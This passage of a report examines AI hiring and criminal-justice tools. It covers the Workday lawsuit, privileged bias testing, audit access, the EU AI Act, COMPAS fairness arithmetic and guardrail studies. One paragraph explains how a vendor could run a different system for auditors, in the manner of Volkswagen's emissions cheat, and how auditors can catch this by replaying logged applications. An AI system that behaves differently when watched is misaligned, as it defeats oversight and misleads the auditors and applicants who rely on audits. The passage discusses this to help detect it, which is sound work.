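On 14 September 2026 the applicants asked Lin to also certify class actions covering race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of these people, and that the applicants' expert didn't analyse age because the data obtained in the case contains no ages. It also says applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112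 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

The comparison between employers is weaker than it sounds, because rejection or silence is the normal outcome with or without AI. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, reports that the applicants cite a Workday witness for figures of more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024, or about one offer for every 13 applications. Detecting an effect would require comparing the rates at which older and younger applicants advanced. The missing age data is a more serious problem for the applicants, and the order of 29 May makes it harder to solve.

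### Tests that nobody outside may see

The applicants asked for the data, code and results of Workday's bias tests. Workday refused, citing attorney-client privilege, which keeps communications with a lawyer confidential when their purpose is legal advice. The privilege protects communications but not the facts behind them, so the applicants argued that a data scientist's code and spreadsheets weren't covered.

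Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that Workday's bias testing was privileged. Workday's lawyers had selected the data for testing and used the results to give legal advice, and Workday hadn't submitted the data to a regulator. In her view, what the lawyers had chosen to test could reveal their thinking. She ruled this way even though she found that the tests had "probative value", as Favro notes in *AI Governance*. Workday had publicly mentioned its bias testing in an "AI Fact Sheet", but Beeler held that advertising the existence of tests outside the lawsuit didn't waive the privilege. Judge Lin upheld the order on 24 June.

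The applicants could still have calculated selection rates themselves from real applications, since privilege doesn't cover an employer's raw records. But Beeler also ruled that Workday didn't control its customers' applicant data. Each customer owns its data under the contract, and Workday has no right to obtain it on demand. The applicants had already subpoenaed some of the employers, and some of those employers told them to ask Workday, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Beeler encouraged the parties to work out the problem together.

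She did order Workday to produce the reports on its own workforce that it submits to two federal agencies, because the company hires with the same tools and the reports could show what it knew about disparities. One of them, the EEO-1, counts employees by job category, race and sex. It leaves out rejected applicants, so no one can calculate a selection rate from it.

A company can test its system thoroughly and advertise that it does so without giving outsiders anything to check. For example, the lawyers for Diallo's vendor might choose 5,000 resumes and find that women with career gaps score six points lower than men with the same gaps. Applicants would benefit if the vendor fixed this, but if it decides that a fix would cost too much, Diallo's lawyers may never learn about the test.

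The argument for privilege is that a vendor that expected to hand every result to its opponents might not run such a test at all, or might choose a mild one it was sure to pass. Confidentiality lets engineers tell a lawyer that the product has a problem while there is still time to correct it. This argument is plausible, and law firms already advise companies accordingly. Ogletree Deakins, for example, recommends starting every significant audit with counsel. But privilege gives the same protection to a company that hides a bad result as to one that acts on it.

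The order has limits that reduce the conflict. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, written by defence lawyers, warns that a company risks losing the privilege if it uses good test results to defend itself in court. It also advises keeping tests done for legal advice separate from those a regulator requires, because material prepared for a regulator generally isn't privileged. Beeler's order doesn't bind other courts, and a company that tests routinely may find it harder to claim that it did so to get legal advice.

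A legal duty to test is more useful to outsiders than voluntary testing, even if the required test is cruder, because vendors can keep their candid internal tests private but must still produce a standard one for others to examine. Some state laws also give employers a reason to disclose their tests, since they have to show them to get credit for them. Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut employers can't defend themselves against a discrimination claim by pointing to their use of automated technology, but the state's human rights commission may consider evidence that they tested for bias, according to Mills. California allows something similar.

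Employers also need access to protect themselves. The haulage company could receive a subpoena for data about the ranker without ever having seen that data or the ranker's test results. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) advises employers to negotiate rights to their applicant data, scoring data and any bias test results before signing a contract.

### What each kind of access can establish

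Outside auditors may be allowed only to send resumes to the system and read its output. Others also receive the logs or the full configuration.

| Access | What an auditor can establish about Diallo's ranker | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Whether a different name or a closed gap changes the score, and how much scores vary between runs | How real applicants fared, and whether the live system is the same |
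| Logs | Which scores, cutoffs and versions the companies used, and who advanced | What an applicant would have scored with a different resume |
| Full configuration, with permission to run it | Which part of the system causes a difference | How real applicants fared, unless the auditor also has the logs |

An auditor who can only query the system could find that removing the 14-month gap raises Diallo's score by eight points, but not whether the prompt asked for continuous employment or the model penalised the gap unprompted. With access to the full configuration, the auditor could see that the prompt never mentions gaps, add an instruction to count total experience, and test whether the penalty disappears. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that query access is inadequate because it doesn't let auditors study a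 system's components separately.

A vendor can still grant query access without revealing trade secrets or anyone's personal data, and this access is enough to prove that a ranker reacts to names. If swapping names regularly moves resumes across the cutoff, the auditor can tell that something is wrong without seeing the prompt. She needs the prompt to locate the fault and the logs to find out who was affected.

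Using logs to compare groups reduces applicants' privacy, since the auditor also needs to know their race and sex. Goodman argues in *Algorithmic Bias and Accountability* that auditing outcomes requires applicants to disclose such information and agree to its retention. That is a lot to ask of people who already expect discrimination.

### When the audited system isn't the one in use

Even an auditor with extensive access may be examining a different system from the one used on real applicants. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. A hiring vendor could do the same more easily by using a different prompt for the auditor's account. It could also learn which resumes the auditor uses and adjust the prompt until the results for those resumes were even across groups.

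Most mismatches between the audited system and the one in use probably have innocent causes. The vendor might replace the model a week after the audit, or test its standard template while the haulage company uses its own weights and cutoff. Whatever the cause, the audit describes a different system from the one that scored Diallo.

The best way for an auditor to check that her copy matches the live system is to replay real applications. She picks entries from the live log, runs the same resumes through her copy, and compares the scores. If Diallo's logged score is 64 but the copy gives her between 80 and 84 in 50 runs, the copy isn't the system that rejected her. A random sample works better than one the vendor selects. If the vendor used a different system for 5% of applications, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of those applications about 92% of the time.

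The vendor could falsify the log as well, so the auditor should choose entries that the employer can confirm from its own records. She can also submit test resumes through the employer's careers page, where the vendor can't easily tell them from real ones. The employer has to agree to this, and someone has to remove the invented candidates before a recruiter calls them. The test resumes should stay secret until the audit is over.

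### What independence requires

Under New York City's rules, an auditor isn't independent if she helped use, develop or distribute the tool, works for the employer or vendor, or has a financial interest in either. But the client can still choose the auditor, pay her and decide whether to hire her again, so an auditor with a reputation for finding problems may run out of clients. Financial auditors face the same pressure, and since 2002 US law has barred them from selling many consulting services to the listed companies they audit.

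Expert auditors with access to source code can still miss adverse impact if the question they examine is too narrow. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues examined the source code of pymetrics, the company whose hiring games the Stanford team later studied. The company paid for the audit, and several of its employees, including its chief executive, co-authored the paper. The auditors found that the software carried out the company's fairness checks as described. The Stanford team found adverse impact in individual positions. Both findings can be correct, because software can apply a fairness check correctly to test data and still produce unequal results among actual applicants.

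An independent auditor therefore needs to choose her own questions, including ones the vendor would prefer to avoid, and her own test resumes and log entries. Her fee shouldn't depend on the result. A regulator could assign auditors from an approved list, so that the client still pays the auditor but doesn't choose her. She also needs the right to publish her findings, after the vendor has had a chance to correct errors and remove genuine trade secrets. If she needs the vendor's consent to publish, she could find that Diallo's ranker penalises women with career gaps and be unable to tell Diallo, Diallo's employer or a court.

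## What changes in policing and the courts

Unlike Amina Diallo, who can apply to another haulage company, a defendant can't choose another court. The state makes decisions about bail, sentencing and parole, even when software informs them, and can lock someone up as a result. In Recital 59 of the AI Act, EU legislators cite this imbalance of power and the risk of surveillance, arrest and loss of liberty as reasons for strict rules.

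Defendants also have rights that job applicants lack. They can usually have a lawyer, see the evidence against them and appeal, and a judge normally has to give reasons for a sentence. A defendant can therefore dispute a score more easily than Diallo can, if someone tells him that software produced one.

It is harder to check whether the score was right, because the available records show arrests, not offences. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites FBI figures showing that American police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. People who reoffend but are not arrested appear in the data as people who did not reoffend. If officers patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will also look more likely to reoffend than people elsewhere who behave the same way.

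### The EU's ban on predicting crime from profiles

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned systems that use only profiling or personality assessment to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban doesn't cover software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. The legislators based the ban on the presumption of innocence, writing in Recital 42 that nobody should be judged on behaviour predicted from traits such as nationality, place of residence, level of debt or type of car.

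Under the EU AI Act, a police force may not feed residents' ages, addresses and debts into a model to get a list of likely burglars. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the ban is narrow and leaves other kinds of crime forecasting lawful. In the European Commission's *Law Enforcement*, a page of worked examples, police may score detained young suspects on their likelihood of reoffending, because facts already link each suspect to a crime. A prison may use a tool that draws on socio-economic data as well as an offender's record, so poverty may raise a convicted person's score even though it can't alone make someone a suspect.

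Software that forecasts where burglaries will happen falls outside both the ban and the high-risk list, as long as it makes no predictions about identifiable people. Where ethnic groups live in different districts of a city, such a forecast can still lead police to patrol mainly one group's districts, and the arrests they make there may then influence the next forecast.

### Which police and court tools are high-risk

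Annex III lists five uses in law enforcement: assessing someone's risk of becoming a victim, lie detection, evaluating the reliability of evidence, assessing the risk of offending or reoffending, and profiling people during investigations. A separate entry covers systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. The European Commission's page *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples for judges.

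| Task | High-risk | Exempt or not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Scoring a defendant's or prisoner's risk | Collecting and sorting past convictions and probation reports for an officer |
| Evidence | Rating a witness's credibility | Indexing documents or enhancing an image |
| Legal research | Choosing precedents by analysing the facts of the case | Searching case law by keyword or area of law |
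| Judgments | Drafting the reasoning or the decision | Improving the style of a judge's own draft |
| Hearings | Possibly, summarising or selecting the key arguments | Transcribing what people said |

A language model can do everything in this table, so a court clerk's use of it could move from the right-hand column to the middle one with a different request. A clerk who asks for a transcript is using an exempt function, but if she then asks which of the defendant's arguments matter most, she is using the model to help interpret the case.

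None of the EU's five high-risk law enforcement uses covers turning body camera audio into a police report. A drafting tool such as Axon's Draft One would therefore probably not be high-risk, unless it also assessed evidence or profiled people. Similarly, the Commission doesn't consider court transcription tools high-risk, even though it accepts that mistakes in a transcript may affect someone's rights.

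Data protection authorities, or bodies that meet the same conditions, will supervise high-risk systems in policing and justice, but they must not interfere with judges' work on cases. Police forces register their systems in a non-public part of the EU database, so a defence lawyer can't look up which tools a force uses.

Police and prosecutors have a separate logging duty under the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, which applies to them in place of the GDPR. Article 25 requires their automated systems to log when someone collects, alters, consults, discloses, combines or erases personal data. For consultation and disclosure, the log must show the date, time and reason and, as far as possible, who saw or received the data. Authorities may use these logs in criminal proceedings.

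A log kept under the EU's Law Enforcement Directive could show that an officer opened a suspect's file at 14:10 and sent it to a summarising tool. It might not include the prompt, the model version or the summary. An investigator would need all three to find out why the summary described the suspect as "evasive". The AI Act's logging duties could fill that gap, but only for high-risk systems. The Directive also forbids decisions based solely on automated processing that seriously harm someone, unless a law authorises them and guarantees at least the right to human intervention.

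### What State v. Loomis allowed

Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that rated him high-risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to a total of eleven years, six of them in confinement.

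Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, treated its weighting of each factor as a trade secret. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he couldn't check the score's accuracy, that the score described groups instead of him, and that it took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments.

On secrecy, the court reasoned that Loomis had seen his scores and a list of 21 questions and answers behind them, such as how often police had arrested him, and could have corrected any mistakes. It accepted that COMPAS identifies high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals, but thought a judge could allow for that by considering other factors. It approved the use of sex because men reoffend more often on average, so ignoring sex would make the scores less accurate. The two sides couldn't agree on how COMPAS used sex, because the method was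 secret. By contrast, an American employer that adjusted test scores by sex would violate Title VII.

The ruling lets judges consider a secret score when they decide whether a low-risk offender can avoid prison, whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, and what conditions to set. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it can't be the deciding factor on supervision. The judge must also give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Any report containing a score must warn the judge that:

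- the company has kept its method secret;
- the scores identify groups and not individuals;
- some studies have questioned whether the scores rate minority offenders too high;
- nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population;
- the tool was not designed for sentencing.

These limits are difficult to apply. A judge who decides that someone can't live safely in the community will often send him to prison, which the score isn't supposed to determine. Loomis's judge later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court accepted this. He may have been right, but people can misjudge what influenced them, as the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues suggests. A judge also can't tell from the warnings how far to discount a score. *Algorithmic Injustice*, a law journal article, argues that the court failed to protect Loomis's right to due process.

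The court's answer on secrecy would be less convincing for a language model. Loomis could check 21 answers. If a model had read his whole file and written that he was likely to reoffend, he could have corrected errors in the file but wouldn't have known which facts had affected the prediction.

### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016, seven weeks before the *Loomis* ruling, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. According to its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, which mainly used them to decide whom to release before trial. They treated a score of 5 or more out of 10 as a prediction of reoffending, and checked whether police arrested each defendant for a new offence within two years.

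| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share rearrested | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| False positive rate: share flagged among those not rearrested | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| False negative rate: share not flagged among those rearrested | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Positive predictive value: share rearrested among those flagged | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

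ProPublica emphasised the two middle rows. Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as White defendants to have a high score. Among those who were rearrested, White defendants had more often received a low score. Northpointe, now part of equivant, "unequivocally" rejected the conclusion of racial bias in *Response to ProPublica*. It based its defence on the bottom row, which shows that a flagged defendant was about equally likely to be rearrested whatever his race, so a high score meant much the same thing for everyone.

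*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a processing error had raised the overall rearrest rate in ProPublica's data from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, so it doesn't settle the dispute over COMPAS.

Chouldechova showed that both sides could be right, because the four measures are tied together by arithmetic. Let p be the base rate, PPV the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. In a group of N people, N × p are rearrested, and the tool correctly flags a share 1 − FNR of them. For each correct flag, there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV false ones. Multiplying these gives the number of false flags, and dividing by the N × (1 − p) people who weren't rearrested gives the false positive rate:

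FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Now suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 30%:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged (60% of those rearrested) | 300 | 180 |
| Flagged in total (so that 60% are correct) | 500 | 300 |
| Falsely flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Not rearrested | 500 | 700 |
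| False positive rate | 40% | About 17% |

Flags are equally reliable in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of people who are rearrested in each. But among people who are not rearrested, those in group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged. No adjustment can make all three measures equal while the groups' rearrest rates differ, unless the tool makes no false flags or flags nobody correctly. This also applies to predictions by a language model or a judge. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) likewise concludes that, except in trivial cases, no tool can satisfy every kind of fairness at once.

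Equalising one measure therefore worsens another. To bring group A's false positive rate down to 17% with the same PPV, the tool would have to miss about 74% of the people in group A who are rearrested, up from 40%. A higher cutoff for group A could also lower its false positive rate, but the groups would no longer have equal PPV. Chouldechova thinks unequal PPV may be the best choice in some cases, but American courts apply their strictest constitutional test when the government treats people differently by race.

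A more accurate tool would reduce the problem. With a PPV of 0.9 and the same FNR, the false positive rates would be about 7% and 3%. COMPAS was much less accurate than that. In ProPublica's analysis, it correctly ranked pairs of defendants by which one was rearrested sooner only about 64% of the time.

The arithmetic shows that some imbalance in COMPAS was unavoidable, but it doesn't show that Northpointe had to accept this much of it or place it where it did. Chouldechova found that, among defendants who weren't rearrested, the odds of a high score were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

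The base rates may also mislead. Suppose that 60% of each group actually reoffend, but police catch five-sixths of the reoffenders in group A and half of those in group B. The records would show base rates of 50% and 30%, as in the example, although the groups reoffended at the same rate. Even a tool that predicted arrests perfectly would rate group A as more dangerous.

A law that demands "no bias" leaves this dispute unresolved, because a vendor could cite equal PPV and a defence lawyer could cite unequal false positive rates, both accurately. A workable rule has to name the measure, the cutoff and the outcome that counts as reoffending. The right measure depends on what happens to people with high scores. If they stay in jail until trial, false positives deserve the most weight, because they mean jailing people who would not have reoffended. If a high score brings help with housing or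 addiction, failing to identify someone who needs it may be worse than a false positive.

### Police reports drafted by AI

Language models in policing mostly write text, so auditors often have no scores from which to calculate error rates. Police reports written with these models can still influence whether prosecutors bring charges and what a judge believes. EFF found with Draft One that it can be impossible to tell which words came from the software.

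California's SB 524 regulates police use of AI to write reports. Governor Newsom signed it on 10 October 2025, according to Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*, and it took effect in January 2026. An officer who uses AI to write all or part of a report must disclose this and sign the report. The police must keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the report, according to the digest published by CalMatters. They must also keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and any video or audio used to produce the report. AGORA's *California SB 524* adds that vendors may not share the data or use it for their own purposes, with some exceptions.

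Suppose a signed report describes a suspect as "agitated". If the word is in the first draft, the software introduced it and the officer left it in. Otherwise, it was added later, probably by the officer. A defence lawyer can compare both versions with the recording and question the officer about any differences. Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association, quoted by the California State Senate, supported the bill because police narratives "become the default truth".

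The records the law requires provide only limited evidence of fairness. An analysis for the California Legislature defines the first draft as the initial text produced solely by AI, so an agency may not have to keep later AI rewrites. The audit trail need not include the prompt or model version, which makes it hard to find out why the software used "agitated". The draft also doesn't count as the officer's statement, so a lawyer may struggle to use an error in it to show that the officer contradicted herself. One defendant's draft can't show whether the software uses that word more often for Black suspects.

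EFF mentions a law in Utah similar to California's. There is little evidence about practice, and most of it concerns speed. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in a New Hampshire police department, which found that AI drafting didn't save officers time, contrary to Axon's claim. That result doesn't establish whether the drafts were accurate or treated suspects equally.

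### Dialect as a sign of race

A drafting tool works from speech, which can signal a person's race even if nobody mentions it. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave five models social media posts in African American English and versions with the same meaning in standard American English, then asked the models to judge the writers. In hypothetical criminal trials, the models chose conviction in about 69% of cases for African American English and 62% for standard English. When asked to choose between a life sentence and death for murder, they chose death in about 28% and 23% of cases, respectively.

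No court would convict someone based on a social media post, so these figures measure an association, not how a model would decide a real case. The models tested, which ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, are also out of date. Training with human feedback taught them to avoid openly negative statements about Black people but did not remove the prejudice against the dialect, and that finding may still hold.

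Tests suggest that the problem extends to newer models and to languages other than English. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) found that every model tested associated dialect speakers with negative traits and made decisions that reflected those associations. The study didn't cover criminal cases, so a police force would still have to test its own tool.

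A name-swap test would miss this bias, because changing a name leaves the dialect intact. A police force could instead have actors give many accounts, each in two dialects, and compare the resulting drafts. It should also check the transcripts. In a 2020 study by Koenecke and colleagues, speech recognition systems from five companies got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. Today's systems are better, but an officer who signs a draft without replaying the recording could still miss a transcription error.

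### Gathering evidence of discrimination with a language model

Lawyers can also use language models to challenge discrimination. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that statistics showing racial disparities in Georgia's death sentences weren't enough to prove discrimination in McCleskey's case. California rejected that approach in its Racial Justice Act of 2020, which lets people challenge a conviction or sentence by showing that prosecutors or courts treated similar cases differently by race. Public defenders rarely have statisticians to prepare this evidence.

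*MERCI Cards* (Komarla and Szymanski, 2026) describes a system from Redo.io, a nonprofit that Komarla founded. Ordinary code compares how often people of different ethnic groups in a county received a particular sentence, using odds ratios, relative risks and significance tests. A language model then explains the results in prose. The model is prompted not to calculate anything, so a lawyer can trace every figure to code that gives the same answer each time. A lawyer must review each report before filing it.

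A MERCI card records one version of a language-model system. It lists the model, the prompt, the background documents, the scoring criteria and their weights, the results, and the decision to release the version or keep working. The team fills in a card even for versions it abandons. Unlike a log of individual outputs, the card includes the reasons for design choices, such as why the team preferred one model to another.

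For the second version, the team compared eleven model configurations on 18 reports and chose one of Anthropic's Opus models. An OpenAI model then scored 30 reports 15 times each on nine criteria, and three experts scored the same reports independently. On a scale from 0 to 1, the OpenAI model's average rating rose from 0.71 for the first version to 0.92 for the second, and the experts' average rose from 0.78 to 0.88.

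About four-fifths of the increase in the model's scores came from three criteria for whether a report interprets its statistics in light of the sample size. This is useful, since a large disparity among 20 people may mean little, but the improvement is narrower than the averages suggest. The team had given five times the usual weight to explaining why statistical methods give different results, yet the experts' score for that criterion fell slightly. Because the team changed several parts of the system at once, Komarla and Szymanski can't establish which change helped.

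The experts also barely agreed with one another, scoring 0.08 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Komarla and Szymanski blame ambiguous criteria and decided not to release this version. They acknowledge that they should have set minimum scores before seeing the results, and that attorneys without technical training can't easily read the cards. They didn't test whether the reports helped lawyers win claims or persuaded judges.

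The prompt also includes an instruction to attribute any disparity to systemic factors, and reports that do so score higher. This prevents any suggestion that an ethnic group is inherently prone to crime. But the sentencing data lack details such as offence severity and plea terms, so they can't establish what caused a disparity. A prosecutor could fairly object that the prompt supplied the explanation before the model had analysed the figures. The attorney reviewing the report should therefore check the interpretation as carefully as the figures and remove any causal claim the data can't support.

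## What guardrails can and cannot do about discrimination

The vendor's two guardrails, a counter-bias instruction and an output filter, did not help Amina Diallo. Vendors can choose among five main kinds of guardrail. Each receives different information, and that information limits what discrimination the guardrail can prevent or detect.

| Guardrail | What goes in | What comes out | How it typically fails |
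|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-bias instruction | An extra line in the prompt | The model's usual output, perhaps changed | The model still reacts to the characteristic, or starts to favour another group |
| Name removal | A resume | The same resume without the name | Other details reveal the group |
| Output classifier | One piece of the model's text | Allow or block | An unfair score with harmless wording passes |
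| Fixed rule or permission check | A fact from the file, or a request and the identity of its sender | Allow or refuse | The rule itself, or an authorised person, discriminates |
| Monitor over many decisions | Logged decisions and group labels | Selection rates and an alarm | The alarm comes after the employer has rejected people |

### Telling the model to ignore race and sex

A counter-bias instruction can be a single sentence, and it can be used with a rented model. Two studies from 2023 found that such instructions nearly eliminated race and sex gaps in simple tests. Karvonen and Marks (2025) reproduced that result and then made the task more realistic.

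In one study, models received about 120 real IT resumes under names that signalled a Black or White man or woman. Each prompt included one of four instructions, which ranged from a one-line reminder that discrimination is illegal to several paragraphs on equal opportunity. When the prompts gave little information about the employer, four open models showed average racial gaps of 2 percentage points or less. The researchers then added Meta's name, office locations and text from its careers page. One model's average gap rose from 2 points to more than 11, and three commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps favoured Black and female candidates, and still did after the researchers deleted Meta's statements about diversity.

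The results for two of the instructions show how hard it is to predict which wording will work. The figures are the gap in interview rates in favour of Black candidates, in percentage points:

| Instruction and prompt | Mistral Small 24B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Legal reminder, simple prompt | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| Legal reminder, company details added | 14.4 | 1.3 |
| Stern warning, simple prompt | 1.8 | 0.5 |
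| Stern warning, company details added | 4.1 | 7.1 |

When the prompt included company details, the warning worked better than the reminder on Mistral's model and worse on GPT-4o. Each figure comes from fewer than 250 pairs of resumes, so chance explains some of the variation. Still, a vendor that tested the reminder on Mistral's model with a prompt without company details would have measured no gap, and could then have sold a system that had a 14-point gap once those details were added.

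Asking the commercial models to reason briefly before answering removed most of the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Every prompt contained a counter-bias instruction, so the experiment shows that these instructions weren't enough to prevent the gaps, but not how large the gaps would have been without them.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested whether telling models to disregard a candidate's name and gender reduces bias. Five models scored 60 resumes in the standard Japanese format under 12 pairs of male and female names. The resumes scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale with female names than with male names. The instruction reduced this gap by about 0.02 points, which could be chance. The study tested only one wording, so another might have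 worked better.

Other 2026 results are mixed. *RupeeBias* (2026) found that a one-sentence request to be fair usually reduced bias in economic guidance for Indian users, but increased it in some models. In *Can Fairness Be Prompted?* (2026), Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro had three small models recommend jobs and news to users described in the prompt only by a pronoun or a role, such as "a senior citizen". They measured how unevenly these cues changed the recommendations. For jobs, one fairness instruction cut the unevenness between age groups by 74% in one model. In another model, each of the three fairness instructions nearly tripled the unevenness between pronouns.

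Vendors can also tell the model that it is a fair-minded expert. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested five models by having them estimate salaries for 2,484 resumes, each in male and female versions. The prompt told the model it was either an ordinary recruiter under time pressure or a senior HR expert with training in ethics or fairness. All five models gave the male versions higher average estimates in both roles, by 1.0% to 2.8%. The expert role widened the gap in some models and narrowed it in others. Part of the gap came from stereotypically male wording in the male versions, such as "decisive".

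Women received higher scores in the Japanese test and lower salary estimates in this one. The two tests used different models and resumes, but a vendor whose product both scores candidates and estimates salaries should test those tasks separately, because an instruction that corrects bias in one could worsen it in the other.

### Editing the model instead of the prompt

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove information about race and sex from inside the model. A model represents each fragment of text it processes as a long list of numbers. The researchers ran synthetic examples about White and Black people through the model, averaged the numbers for each group and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction along which the model's representations of the two groups differ. They found a direction for sex in the same way.

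During screening, a program moves every fragment's numbers to the midpoint along that direction:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the list of numbers, u is the direction, v·u is the position of v along u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If those averages are 4 and −2, b is 1. The edit sets every fragment's position along u to 1 and leaves the numbers otherwise unchanged.

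The edit reduced the gaps, averaged across the four instructions, to below 2.5 points in every setting, even when the only clue to race was membership of a college alumni group. With one of the instructions, a sex gap of 5.4 points remained. The edit also lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points. In one model it raised the share of candidates accepted from 54% to 67%, so an employer using it might need to reset its cutoff.

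Editing is the most promising of these methods for direct reactions to race or sex, but it requires access to the model's internal numbers, which Diallo's vendor lacks because it rents its model. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) warns that reducing one bias by editing or prompting can make others worse. A vendor that edited out reactions to race would need to test again for bias by age and disability.

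### Removing names

Name-removal software deletes the name from a resume or replaces it with a placeholder. When Hoffstedde and colleagues did this, the advantage for women almost disappeared. The male and female versions had differed only in their names, so removing the names made them identical. The result confirms that the models had been reacting to names, but not that removing names would work on real resumes, which contain other clues to gender.

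One model, GPT-4o, refused 42% of the requests that contained the placeholder. The researchers attribute this to a clash with the model's safety filter. If a vendor's software treated a refusal as a missing score, this conflict between two guardrails might prevent many applicants from reaching the recruiter.

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested whether other details in a resume can lead to bias once the name is removed. From 100 neutral resumes for jobs in Singapore, they made 4,000 versions, varying languages, hobbies, volunteering and other activities to suggest a man or woman from one of four ethnic groups. The 18 models they tested could generally infer the group from these details, and they favoured resumes associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Asking the models to explain their choices sometimes increased the bias, so written reasoning isn't a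 dependable remedy either.

In Diallo's case, the software could also delete the mention of the Senegalese women's association. That would hide her origin and sex, but also her experience keeping an organisation's books, which is relevant to the job. A better edit would be to replace the entry with "treasurer of a voluntary association". Someone would have to check that the software made such changes correctly, and her career gap would still be visible.

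### Filtering one output at a time

An output classifier checks the text a language model produces and allows or blocks it. The classifier may be a list of forbidden words or another language model. It can catch open discrimination, such as text that gives "too old" as a reason for rejecting an applicant.

In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 classifiers on more than 100,000 examples from eight fields, based on over 150 policy documents. The human resources part covers discriminatory hiring, workplace misconduct, privacy violations and unethical behaviour by employees, and refers to companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon. For each rule, language models wrote texts that broke it and harmless texts on the same topic. The law part includes discrimination in legal processes and fabricated evidence.

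The most sensitive classifier, a version of IBM's Granite Guardian, caught 87% to 89% of the harmful HR texts, depending on the type of company. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught less than 3%, perhaps because its makers designed it for other kinds of harm. On one set of HR texts, Meta's LlamaGuard 4 caught 24%, fewer than the 39% caught by the older LlamaGuard 2. An employer that buys a general safety filter may therefore get little protection against discriminatory text.

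Even a perfect classifier would have passed Diallo's result, because a score of 64 and the phrase "limited recent experience" contain nothing improper. They become evidence of disparate impact only if women receive such results more often than men, and the filter has no other results to compare them with.

### Fixed rules, permissions and the November 2026 audit

A fixed rule is ordinary code, such as a check that a resume lists payroll experience. It gives the same answer every time, and an auditor can read it. But it can also discriminate consistently. For example, a rule that rejected everyone with an employment gap of more than 12 months would exclude Diallo on every run.

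Permission checks control who may change a rule or approve an exception. They matter for discrimination because a manager could waive a requirement only for friends or only for men. The deployment audit that Roy and colleagues published in November 2026 tested permissions as well as judgements.

The part on judgements used the 210 synthetic resumes for 14 Indian jobs described earlier. Four models judged them in six ways: a yes or no, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two resumes, and a ranking of four. Fifteen experts reviewed the job descriptions and pairs of resumes, and about 80% of their judgements agreed with the intended order. The table shows the share of jobs in which a model's average verdict fell after the researchers removed three required qualifications:

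| Model | Yes or no | Grade from 1 to 5 | Score from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 36% | 71% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86% | 100% | 100% |
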